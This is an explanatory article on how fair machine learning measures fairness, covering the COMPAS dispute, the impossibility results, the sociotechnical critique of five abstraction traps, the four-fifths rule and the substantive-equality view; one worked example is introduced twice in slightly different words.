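# Fairness metrics and social context: the sociotechnical critique of fair machine learning

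## How fairness is measured in machine learning

Fair machine learning is a branch of computer science that studies how predictive software treats different groups of people, and how to stop it from treating some groups worse than others. Courts use such software to help decide whom to release before trial, banks to decide whom to lend to, and employers to decide whom to hire. Much of the field's work relies on fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a model's predictions, errors or decisions across groups such as races or sexes. Critics object that these formulas leave out the social context of a decision, meaning the institutions, people, history and norms that surround it and produce its data. Their critique is called "sociotechnical" because they treat a technology and the people and institutions that make it work as one system. Its best-known version, from 2019, lists five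 "abstraction traps" that the field falls into. If the critics are right, a system can satisfy a fairness metric and still have an important disparity that the metric does not measure.

### From a record to a decision

A predictive model uses facts about a person, called features, to compute a score, which usually estimates how likely that person is to have some outcome. Developers build the model from past cases with a recorded outcome, called the label. A bank's label might be whether a borrower repaid a loan. For a tool that courts use before trial, the label might be whether police arrested a released defendant again. Labels often stand in for something that is harder to record, as when a court cares about whether a defendant commits another crime but the label records arrests.

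To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold. People who score above it get one treatment and everyone else gets another. In practice, a judge can also set bail, order supervision or ignore the score, but Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that researchers in this field mostly reduce the choice to two options, such as release or detain, or grant or deny.

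The sensitive attribute A is the characteristic, such as race, that defines the groups being compared. The label Y is 1 if a person has the outcome, and the decision D is 1 if the model flags that person. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the features is called "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this approach because other features tend to carry the same information. For example, a model with no field for race can recover much of that information from address and work history. So researchers compare results across groups instead.

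### Three metrics

**Demographic parity** requires the model to flag the same share of each group. For groups a and b, with the vertical bar read as "among people with":

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

This formula does not use the label, which is an advantage for anyone who distrusts the label or thinks the groups' different base rates are themselves unjust. Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass if it approved the same percentage of each. They also objected that when base rates differ, even a model that predicts every outcome correctly fails the metric.

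**Equalized odds** is the alternative they proposed. It compares only people who turned out alike:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this is the true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. With y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. Both rates must match across groups, as they always do for a perfect model. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, then matches too, because it is one minus the true positive rate.

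**Predictive parity** swaps the condition and the event. Among the people the model flags, an equal share in each group must have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. If PPV is equal across groups, flagged people in each group are equally likely to have that outcome.

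Equalized odds and predictive parity, the two metrics that use the label, suit different people. Mitchell and colleagues associate equalized odds with the people being assessed, because a defendant who will not reoffend wants the same chance of release as any other such defendant. Predictive parity suits the official making the decision, who knows whether the model flagged the defendant but cannot know whether the defendant will reoffend.

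### The COMPAS dispute

This choice of viewpoint became a public dispute in May 2016, when the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, none of which asked about race. *Machine Bias* opened with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 and had a few juvenile misdemeanours on her record when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. Vernon Prater, who is white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had previously served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden's risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10 and Prater's at 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

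Two cases prove very little, so the reporters obtained the scores of thousands of people whom the authorities in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters took a new arrest within two years as the label. They counted any score from 5 to 10 as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide told users that medium and high scores draw more attention from supervising agencies. The counts they published give these rates:

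| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

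ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS focused on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be rated higher-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to be rated low-risk. COMPAS therefore falls far short of equalized odds.

Northpointe responded by citing the bottom row, which shows that the tool came close to predictive parity: defendants rated higher-risk were rearrested at roughly the same rate in both groups. The company said an unbiased rule should be expected to produce a gap in errors when groups have different distributions of scores. It also dismissed the error figures as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". ProPublica replied that practitioners are not the only people with a stake. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not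 rearrested, 805 had been rated higher-risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might look unbiased to the judge but biased to the defendant.

The gap in error rates remained when researchers rechecked it. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, raised it so that only scores of 8 and above counted, and still found a large imbalance. She also tested whether criminal history explained the gap. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.72, which is still a substantial difference. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), later found a processing error that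 had inflated the overall rearrest rate in the data, but correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

So both sides had their main numbers roughly right. Could Northpointe have satisfied both standards by building a better tool?

### Why the metrics conflict

Short of near-perfect prediction, no, and Chouldechova's explanation needs one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, FPR for its false positive rate and FNR for its false negative rate. In any group,

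FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate follows from the base rate p, the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), with no assumption about how the model works. Out of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them. The PPV is the fraction of flags that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

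Suppose a model is applied to two groups of 100 people, with a base rate of 50% in the first and 20% in the second. In both groups it has a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, so a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group and the model misses the same fraction of positive cases.

Suppose a model is applied to two groups of 100 people, and in each group it catches 80% of those with the outcome and has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80%. In the first group, 50 people have the outcome. The model correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 20 people have the outcome. The model correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 people without it, a false positive rate of 5%. A person without the outcome is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group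 as in the second, although nobody has treated the groups differently at any step. Demographic parity also fails, since the model flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second.

To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the model could catch only 10 of the 50 people it is looking for, a false negative rate of 80%. Raising the second group's false positive rate to match the first's is impossible, because at a PPV of 80% it cannot exceed 6.25% even if the model catches everyone. For the COMPAS data, Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates at an equal PPV would push the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal PPVs and use a different cut-off for each group. Even modest differences in PPV allow a wide range of error rates. But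 with different cut-offs, two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their race.

The harm caused by a gap in false positive rates depends on what happens to people rated high-risk. Chouldechova analyzed a simple sentencing rule that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum penalty and those rated low-risk the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds a year, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts.

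*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores without a threshold. It considered three conditions. Calibration means that in each group, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. The two balance conditions require that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

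Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p. If h is the average score of people in the group with the outcome and l that of people without it, then p × h + (1 − p) × l = p, which rearranges to l = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h). Two groups with different base rates can share the same h and l only when h is 1 and l is 0, which means the model never errs. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that satisfying the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem covers any procedure for assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human experts.

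The proofs show that when base rates differ, an imperfect score must fail at least one reasonable standard of fairness, but which one it fails is open to choice. ProPublica's headline about this research, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, is therefore a bit too strong. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the real disagreement is an ethical one about what fairness means, and Chouldechova likewise called fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

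### What the formulas leave out

Hardt and colleagues call metrics of this kind, including their own, "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of the label, the prediction and the group. With two groups, a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no prediction, that distribution can be described by eight counts. For COMPAS they are 990, 805, 532 and 1,369 for Black defendants and 1,139, 349, 461 and 505 for white defendants. Every rate in the table above is calculated from these counts, so anything that does not change them cannot change a metric's result.

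The calculation does not account for how the label was recorded. The 805 wrongly flagged people were not arrested, which Chouldechova concedes is not the same as not reoffending. She cites FBI figures according to which police forces clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, the error rates can mislead, and the problem would not be visible in the eight counts.

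The formulas also leave out who uses the score and for what. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal over a stolen lawnmower, with the prosecutor recommending a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, one of the tool's creators, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months. ProPublica also found a judge in California who valued risk scores mainly for filling places in treatment programmes. A false positive rate counts a flag the same way whether it lengthens a sentence, opens a place in treatment or goes unread. The formulas also omit alternatives that nobody offered, such as the text-message reminders of court dates that Mitchell and colleagues mention as an alternative to bail or jail.

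Chouldechova's equation takes the base rate, p, as given. The base rates of 51% and 39% in Broward County could reflect where police patrol, who can find work, how people behave, or a mixture of these, and the equation would give the same result. Hardt and colleagues proved a general version of this point about their own approach. Two situations can differ in how group, features and outcome depend on one another, and in whether people consider them fair, yet produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart.

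## The sociotechnical critique and its five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model on its own is the wrong kind of thing to be fair or unfair, however much a formula records about it. On this view, if a test based on eight counts misses what matters, as Hardt and colleagues' proof suggests, a test that records more about the model would repeat the mistake. Two of the paper's five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, are computer scientists who had helped to devise one of the metrics it criticises. The paper calls most individual papers on fair machine learning excellent on their own terms, but objects to the method they share.

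### What kind of thing can be fair

Introductory computer science courses teach students to treat a system as a black box, described by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. This is abstraction, which means describing a system by selected features and leaving out the rest. Selbst and colleagues accept that computer science could not do without it. For example, a programmer can use a sorting routine without knowing how it works or where the list came from.

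They argue that fairness can't be treated the same way, because fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and a predictive model is only one part of such a system. Calling the model fair is a category error, which means ascribing to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have, like calling a single juror unanimous. A model's error rates still affect how fairly a court treats people, just as each juror's vote affects whether the jury is unanimous. But the error rates alone can't establish that the court is fair, since one vote isn't enough to tell whether the jury agreed.

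So a lot depends on where researchers draw the boundary of the system they study. Selbst and colleagues describe three places to draw it, which they call frames:

- The **algorithmic frame** contains only the model. Developers ask how well it captures the relation between features and labels, and whether it will do as well on new cases of the same kind. They take the features and labels as given, often because those happened to be the data they could get. Fairness has no definition here, since a good fit is the only goal.
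- The **data frame** brings the inputs and outputs inside the boundary. Researchers can now question a label or compare error rates by race. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all belong in this frame.
- The **sociotechnical frame** adds the people and institutions that act on the model's output.

Someone evaluating a pretrial tool in the algorithmic frame asks how accurately it predicts missed court dates. In the data frame, they ask whether its errors affect Black and white defendants equally, and in the sociotechnical frame, they ask whom the court detains. Each of the five traps is a way of mistaking an answer to one of the first two questions for an answer to the third.

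### The framing trap

Designers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system they want to be fair. A pretrial risk assessment, for example, estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or, in some versions, commit a crime while on release. But people judge whether the court acted fairly by its decision to release the defendant on a promise to return, set bail or order detention. The judge who makes that decision may follow the score, override it or ignore it.

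Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so that it satisfies demographic parity exactly. The judge overrides some of these recommendations, releasing 3 of the 30 in group a and 12 of the 30 in group b, and detains nobody else. The court then detains 27 people from group a and 18 from group b, half as many again. With R = 1 for a recommendation to detain, the detention rate in either group is

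P(detained | A) = P(R = 1 | A) × P(detained | R = 1, A) + P(R = 0 | A) × P(detained | R = 0, A)

The designer controls how often the tool recommends detention, but the judge decides whether to follow each recommendation. A fairness guarantee that covers only the recommendations therefore does not ensure that the judge's decisions are fair.

A fairness guarantee can fail even when the judge, unlike the one in this example, treats the groups the same. Designers often tie a guarantee to particular cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. A judge who detains only people with the highest scores has in effect moved the cut-off, and groups that matched at the old cut-off may no longer match.

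For each trap, Selbst and colleagues take a remedy from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. The remedy for this trap is "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing with both the technical parts and the people in view. A mobile phone, for example, can make calls only because network companies, regulators and standards bodies maintain the system it depends on. In a court, this approach would mean studying judges' incentives and habits along with the software, though it doesn't mean that anyone can engineer a judge's decision.

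Taken literally, the advice would have no limit, because everything in a courthouse connects to something else. Selbst and colleagues concede that including the entire network would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask for a boundary that includes at least one technical element and one social element, and say that even this gives better results. In the example above, this modest demand would mean collecting the judge's override rates and computing the metric on detentions.

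### The portability trap

Designers fall into the portability trap when they overlook that a tool suited to one social context can mislead or do harm in another. Programmers are trained to overlook this because they learn to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning reinforces the habit, since its practitioners sort problems by type of task. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all "classification", so the same method appears to fit all three.

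Fairness research adopted this habit. Many researchers choose one fairness metric, treat it as a module, and train a model to do well on a combination of that metric and accuracy. Selbst and colleagues single out one well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier. Each method depends on assumptions that may hold in a bank but fail in a courtroom, such as the assumption that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter.

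In the pretrial case, the obvious error would be to apply an algorithm built to predict good hires, and its fairness definition, to defendants. Moving a tool from one court to another can also go wrong, because local concerns about fairness differ. Computer scientists have statistical methods for adapting a model to a new population, but these represent the change of context as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels. Two places can have the same joint distribution and still differ in what makes a decision fair, which is close to what Hardt and colleagues had proved about their own metric.

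Avoiding the framing trap can make a model less portable. A designer who carefully builds one court's judges and procedures into a model produces one that fits that court and perhaps no other. Selbst and colleagues accept that a county that wants a risk assessment may therefore have to pay for a study of its own courthouse.

Their remedy comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied why light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa. The engineers had assumed different standards for electrical ports, and had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use "scripts". Selbst and colleagues advise researchers to write their scripts down, stating the code's intended uses and where it stops being reliable. They also warn against calling code "fair", because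 the label encourages others to reuse the code without asking what made it fair.

### The formalism trap

The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the whole meaning of fairness. Even if one of the definitions is right, mathematics alone can't establish which. Proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues show that the definitions conflict, and the choice between them can only be made by looking at the setting. When a screening program wrongly rejects a job application, the candidate loses the chance at the job, while wrongly passing one means an extra interview for the employer. When a pretrial tool wrongly flags a defendant, that person may go to jail. Selbst and colleagues therefore think that a court might care most about equal false positive rates, though they add that readers may weigh the errors differently. Their argument requires only that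 the reasons for choosing a definition come from the setting, not from the formulas.

More fundamentally, the definitions may all fail to describe fairness. Selbst and colleagues name three features of fairness that every formula leaves out.

**Procedurality.** An employer breaks US law by firing somebody because of race, but generally not by firing the same person for another reason, even though the outcome is identical. Fairness metrics compare outcomes, while legality depends mostly on how people reached them.

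**Contextuality.** Most distinctions people draw are harmless. The philosopher and legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that "discrimination" means wrongful discrimination, and that only cultural context shows which distinctions are wrong. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a sociologist and legal scholar, likewise says the concept depends on knowing how a particular society ranks its groups. Even the law, which Selbst and colleagues consider too narrow a guide, has different rules for race and disability, for schools and housing, and for public and private bodies.

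**Contestability.** People argue about what fairness requires, and courts, legislatures and campaigns change the answer. A programmer who writes one answer into software has chosen one side of that argument without any public process.

### How the 80% rule became a metric

The best worked example of the formalism trap comes from US employment law. Under the doctrine of "disparate impact", a hiring practice can be unlawful because it shuts out a protected group, even if nobody intended that. The 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, comes from federal guidelines used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

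Evidence of this kind is only the first step in a case. The employer can answer that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women pass a lifting test. The ratio is 50%, far below the threshold. A warehouse whose staff lift heavy boxes all day might defend the test successfully, but a call centre with the same pass rates could not.

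Computer scientists nevertheless turned the opening step into a metric and gave it the name of the whole doctrine. In a 2015 paper, whose authors included Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, a dataset "has disparate impact" if

P(D = 1 | A = minority) / P(D = 1 | A = majority) ≤ 0.8

where D = 1 is the favourable decision. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced what changed on the way from the guidelines to this formula. "Evidence of" disparate impact became disparate impact itself. A rule of thumb for certain federal agencies and employment decisions became a test for any decision about anyone. And the comparison with the most successful group became a comparison with the majority, so the formula cannot register a case in which the majority fares worse.

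The ratio is weak even as an opening step. Watkins and colleagues report that US courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which measure how easily chance could have produced a gap. The ratio and these tests can give opposite results. An employer who hires two of five women and three of five men has a ratio of 67% and fails, although a single different choice would have reversed the result. An employer who hires 45% of 10,000 women and 50% of 10,000 men has a ratio of 90% and passes, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Before running any test, the parties must also agree on whom to compare. If women say that New York hires too few of them as firefighters for Brooklyn, the right comparison could be the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and courts settle such questions case by case.

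The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a screening, the pass rates look similar, with a ratio of 92%, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's.

The 80% threshold still spread to fairness software. Watkins and colleagues examined seven software packages for measuring fairness in February 2022 and found that six suggested it. The documentation for one of them, Aequitas, extended the threshold to other metrics and treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. By that standard, ProPublica's figures for COMPAS would fail on false positive rates, with a ratio of 1.9, and pass on positive predictive value, with a ratio of 1.07. Neither result would establish a legal finding of disparate impact. The seventh package, Microsoft's Fairlearn, offered no threshold, and its documentation warned about the portability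 trap. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% from IBM's package instead.

The rule has since become an example of contestability too, because its legal basis is in dispute and a program with 0.8 written into it will keep applying that threshold whatever the outcome. Federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978. In June 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded that their disparate impact framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive rules on disparate impact, effective January 2027 according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. In *A Labor Day Prescription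 for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine, arguing that it rests on the provisions of the Civil Rights Act itself and that these provisions cover hiring by AI.

### Who decides which definition wins

Selbst and colleagues suggest asking which group's problem each mathematical definition of fairness solves, without concluding that researchers should give up such definitions. Mitchell and colleagues pair equalized odds with defendants and predictive parity with officials, which fits this advice well.

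The framework behind it comes from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker. When a technology is new, different groups disagree about what problem it should solve, which Pinch and Bijker call "interpretive flexibility". The disagreement ends in "closure", when the relevant groups consider the problem solved. The winning design is not necessarily the best one. Often a powerful company had a stake in the outcome, or somebody redefined the problem to match an existing solution.

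Selbst and colleagues fear a closure of the latter kind, in which everyone agrees that fairness is whatever a formula measures because a formula is what computer scientists can supply. Companies that sell risk assessments want the matter settled, and the people whom courts assess have little voice in it. Researchers could become "accidental kingmakers" by listening to the people they already know. Selbst and colleagues advise keeping the definition open for longer and working with the people affected or with organisations that represent them. In a pretrial system, designers could supply some of what a metric leaves out by using a model that lawyers can interpret and giving the defence a formal opportunity to challenge a score if the data contain an error or the client's situation is unusual.

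### The ripple effect trap

The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Even a well-chosen definition of fairness describes the court as it was before the tool was introduced.

Without a risk assessment tool, a probation officer who has met the defendant makes a recommendation, and the judge forms a view of the risk. Both may be biased, which is the usual argument for introducing a tool. Once there is a score, the judge may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence on the court. The judge's habits may also change after seeing more scores, so behaviour in the first month is a poor guide to behaviour in the third year.

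A prediction tool can also shift the purpose of the decision it informs. Selbst and colleagues give the example of sentencing, where criminal law recognises at least seven reasons to punish, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score bears mainly on one of them, incapacitation, which means confining dangerous people to protect the public. If judges have a number for only that aim, they may come to give it more weight, even though no legislature ranked it first.

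Nobody can forecast all of this, but STS researchers have documented some recurring patterns. In "reinforcement politics", a term from the computer scientist Rob Kling, groups use a new technology to strengthen the position they already hold. The sociologist Stephen Barley observed this when two similar hospitals acquired CT scanners, and radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machine and interpret its images. Another pattern is "reactivity", in which people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it, as borrowers do to raise a credit score. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses what the question is for has a reason to lie, and a model built on honest answers will then misjudge both liars and honest defendants.

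A tool can also come under the control of people with different goals. A county might adopt a risk assessment to release more people, then elect a government that uses the same scores to detain more. Selbst and colleagues recommend planning for such scenarios and running a pilot first, which could at least show whether judges follow the tool's recommendations.

### The solutionism trap

All the remedies so far assume that someone will build a system. The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A designer who starts from a model and keeps adding social context may end up with a good model without ever asking whether to have one.

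Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which modelling is likely to fail however carefully people do it. In one, the meaning of fairness is disputed or changing, but a model requires a fixed definition. In the other, the social system is too complex, or too much of it can't be measured. They argue that without enough information, an approximation is as likely to make matters worse as better, so a rough model isn't necessarily better than none. They support this strong claim with reasoning, not data. The claim also applies to the judges whom a tool would assist, since they work from approximations too.

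A designer of a pretrial tool would need to know how police, prosecutors and judges bias the records, how poverty affects crime, and whether "failure to appear" mostly identifies people who are poor. The designer should then compare the tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as a presumption that people charged with non-violent crimes go free until trial. Sometimes the designer should shelve the project and publish the findings. Designers do not always have that choice. In Pennsylvania, for example, a statute requires a risk assessment for sentencing.

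### The traps as a checklist

For practical use, Selbst and colleagues suggest taking the traps in reverse, so that the question of whether to build comes first:

1. Is a technical tool appropriate here at all, given the local politics? (solutionism)
2. Will it change people's behaviour predictably enough that it still addresses the same problem after its arrival? (ripple effect)
3. Can it accommodate procedure, context and dispute, as fairness requires? (formalism)
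4. Do its assumptions match the place where people will use it? (portability)
5. Does the analysis include the people and data that matter for fairness in that place? (framing)

A team may go ahead without a good answer to every question, provided that it publishes the unresolved ones as limitations. Researchers who work far from any application can contribute by modelling one human action or by stating where their results stop applying. The checklist rests on argument and historical analogy, and Selbst and colleagues did not test whether teams that use it produce fairer decisions.

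They also don't claim to be very original. Lucy Suchman, in a 1987 book, and Phil Agre, in a 1997 essay, had similarly argued that the habits of computer science were frustrating the social aims of an earlier generation of AI research. That criticism has had to be repeated, and the new version may also have little effect. According to *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), most machine learning researchers still treat sociotechnical thinking as external to their work and seldom engage with it in depth.

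Designers' habits may be only part of the problem. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) argue that accounts like Selbst and colleagues' blame designers' simplistic picture of society, and so neglect the limits of the technology and the actions of its users. They spent more than 100 hours observing an English programme that used machine learning to help prevent falls among older people, and reviewed 22 studies of similar projects. Some of the problems they found did not come from misunderstanding society. One hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while installing a warning system, so the data no longer matched the model's expected input. In the falls programme, people tried to work out which services to offer by looking at the features the model relied on most, but no service could change those features.

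The objection is a fair criticism of the diagnosis, but less so of the list of traps. Users are central to the framing and ripple effect traps, which involve judges who override scores and defendants who slant their answers. Selbst and colleagues also accept that some systems are too complex to model. But they stress the training and culture of computer scientists as the cause, and Reinmund and colleagues show that better-trained designers would still face problems.

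### Institutions abstract too

Programmers use abstractions, which leave out detail, and so do other people. A caseworker's file on a client is an abstraction, as is a manager's summary of a hundred files. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out that no large organisation could function without abstractions, since each person needs a simplified account of what the others are doing. The useful question is therefore which abstractions are faulty.

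A "misabstraction" is a faulty abstraction, one that omits critical information about its context and causes problems when people use it in the system it was meant for. Designers first take a problem out of its setting and simplify it. Somebody later puts the finished tool back into that setting, where the details the designers left out still matter. For example, an employment agency might introduce software to mediate between caseworkers and jobseekers, and lose the face-to-face conversations in which caseworkers used to learn about a person's circumstances.

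To locate such failures, de Troya and colleagues divide Selbst and colleagues' sociotechnical frame into three: operational, organisational and institutional. Their algorithmic frame is wider than the earlier one, as it takes in data, software and fairness criteria. They then applied the scheme to a 2021 call for tenders from the UWV, the Dutch public employment service, which wanted a system to match jobseekers with vacancies by skill. The tender comprised 17 documents, six of them about what the system had to do. The analysis found a gap in every frame:

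| Frame | What it covers | What the tender lacked | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Model, data, software, performance measures | Any metric or minimum standard for the recommendations, overall or by group | The system works worse for some groups and nobody notices |
| Operational | Caseworkers' use of the system | A clear way for caseworkers to see why the system proposed a match | Caseworkers can't give useful feedback or spot a discriminatory pattern |
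| Organisational | Management, training, complaints | A way for jobseekers to complain about the system | Poor recommendations go uncorrected |
| Institutional | Laws, standards, informal norms | Any reference to anti-discrimination law | The supplier has no contractual reason to test for bias |

Each gap contributes to the next. Because the tender did not mention discrimination law, it did not require an audit for bias. A supplier could then meet every requirement without comparing results across groups, and a jobseeker who saw worse vacancies as a result would have no obvious place to complain. De Troya and colleagues call tracing a problem back in this way a "sociotechnical stack trace", after the list of steps that programmers consult when software crashes. A computer scientist who checked only the finished model would find only the last stage of a problem that began in procurement.

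The tender covered social requirements such as security and privacy at length, down to the procedure for reporting a leak of personal data. Selbst and colleagues roughly advise considering the social context, but that advice would not have been enough here, because the tender already addressed the social context and still left out a large part of it.

The case is weak evidence of harm because de Troya and colleagues analyzed a specification for a system that nobody had yet built. They acknowledge that the UWV may already have had a complaints office, and discrimination law can apply even if a tender doesn't mention it. Their definition is also hard to apply in advance, because an omission counts as a misabstraction only if the missing information was critical, and designers often don't learn that until the tool is in use. De Troya and colleagues could identify the gaps in this tender because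 earlier hiring systems had already gone wrong in those ways. They say the method will not necessarily reveal every important factor, and it is likely to do worst with the first system of its kind.

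## The view that the injustice lies outside the decision

The Dutch employment service could have closed every gap in its tender and still have bought software to sort people whose schooling and work histories were unequal long before they registered. Some critics who draw on political philosophy think that this earlier inequality, and what happens to people after a decision goes against them, matter more than anything in the software. They think researchers who test only the decision will miss most of the injustice, even if they test it well. Green (2022) makes the fullest case for this view in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*.

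### A tool that never errs

Green considers the best possible pretrial risk assessment, a tool that predicts every rearrest correctly. With the base rates that ProPublica found in Broward County, it would flag 51 of every 100 Black defendants and 39 of every 100 white defendants. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity exactly. A court that detained everyone the tool flagged would still jail Black defendants at 1.3 times the rate of white defendants.

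Green thinks this court would be punishing Black communities for conditions created by discrimination. His argument applies even when the data are accurate. He accepts that Black defendants in the United States are on average at higher risk of committing crimes, even after allowing for biased policing in the records, and he attributes the difference to past and present oppression. A test for demographic parity would show the gap in detention rates. But enforcing parity on a perfect tool would mean releasing some defendants who will be rearrested or detaining some who won't, and the difference in risk would remain either way.

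The perfect tool achieves formal equality, the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. It applies one standard to everyone, using only their characteristics at the moment of the decision. Green contrasts this with substantive equality, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and others. Applying it means considering whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy, in which one group treats another as inferior, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. A college that admits students strictly by grades and test scores satisfies formal equality even if its Black applicants had far fewer chances to earn good grades.

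### Unequal groups and high stakes

The proofs that fairness metrics conflict apply when base rates differ. Green asks why they differ and why the decision has such high stakes. In his account, the conflict becomes a serious dilemma when an oppressed group has higher rates of whatever counts against people in the decision, and the decision punishes people for it or denies them something. Reformers can work to reduce the disparity between groups or to change what the decision does in response.

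Green calls the first kind of reform the relational response and bases it on work by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow. In college admissions, it would mean narrowing the racial gap in schooling, so that colleges have to choose between a uniform standard and affirmative action for fewer applicants. The structural response, from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, would make the admissions decision matter less by creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

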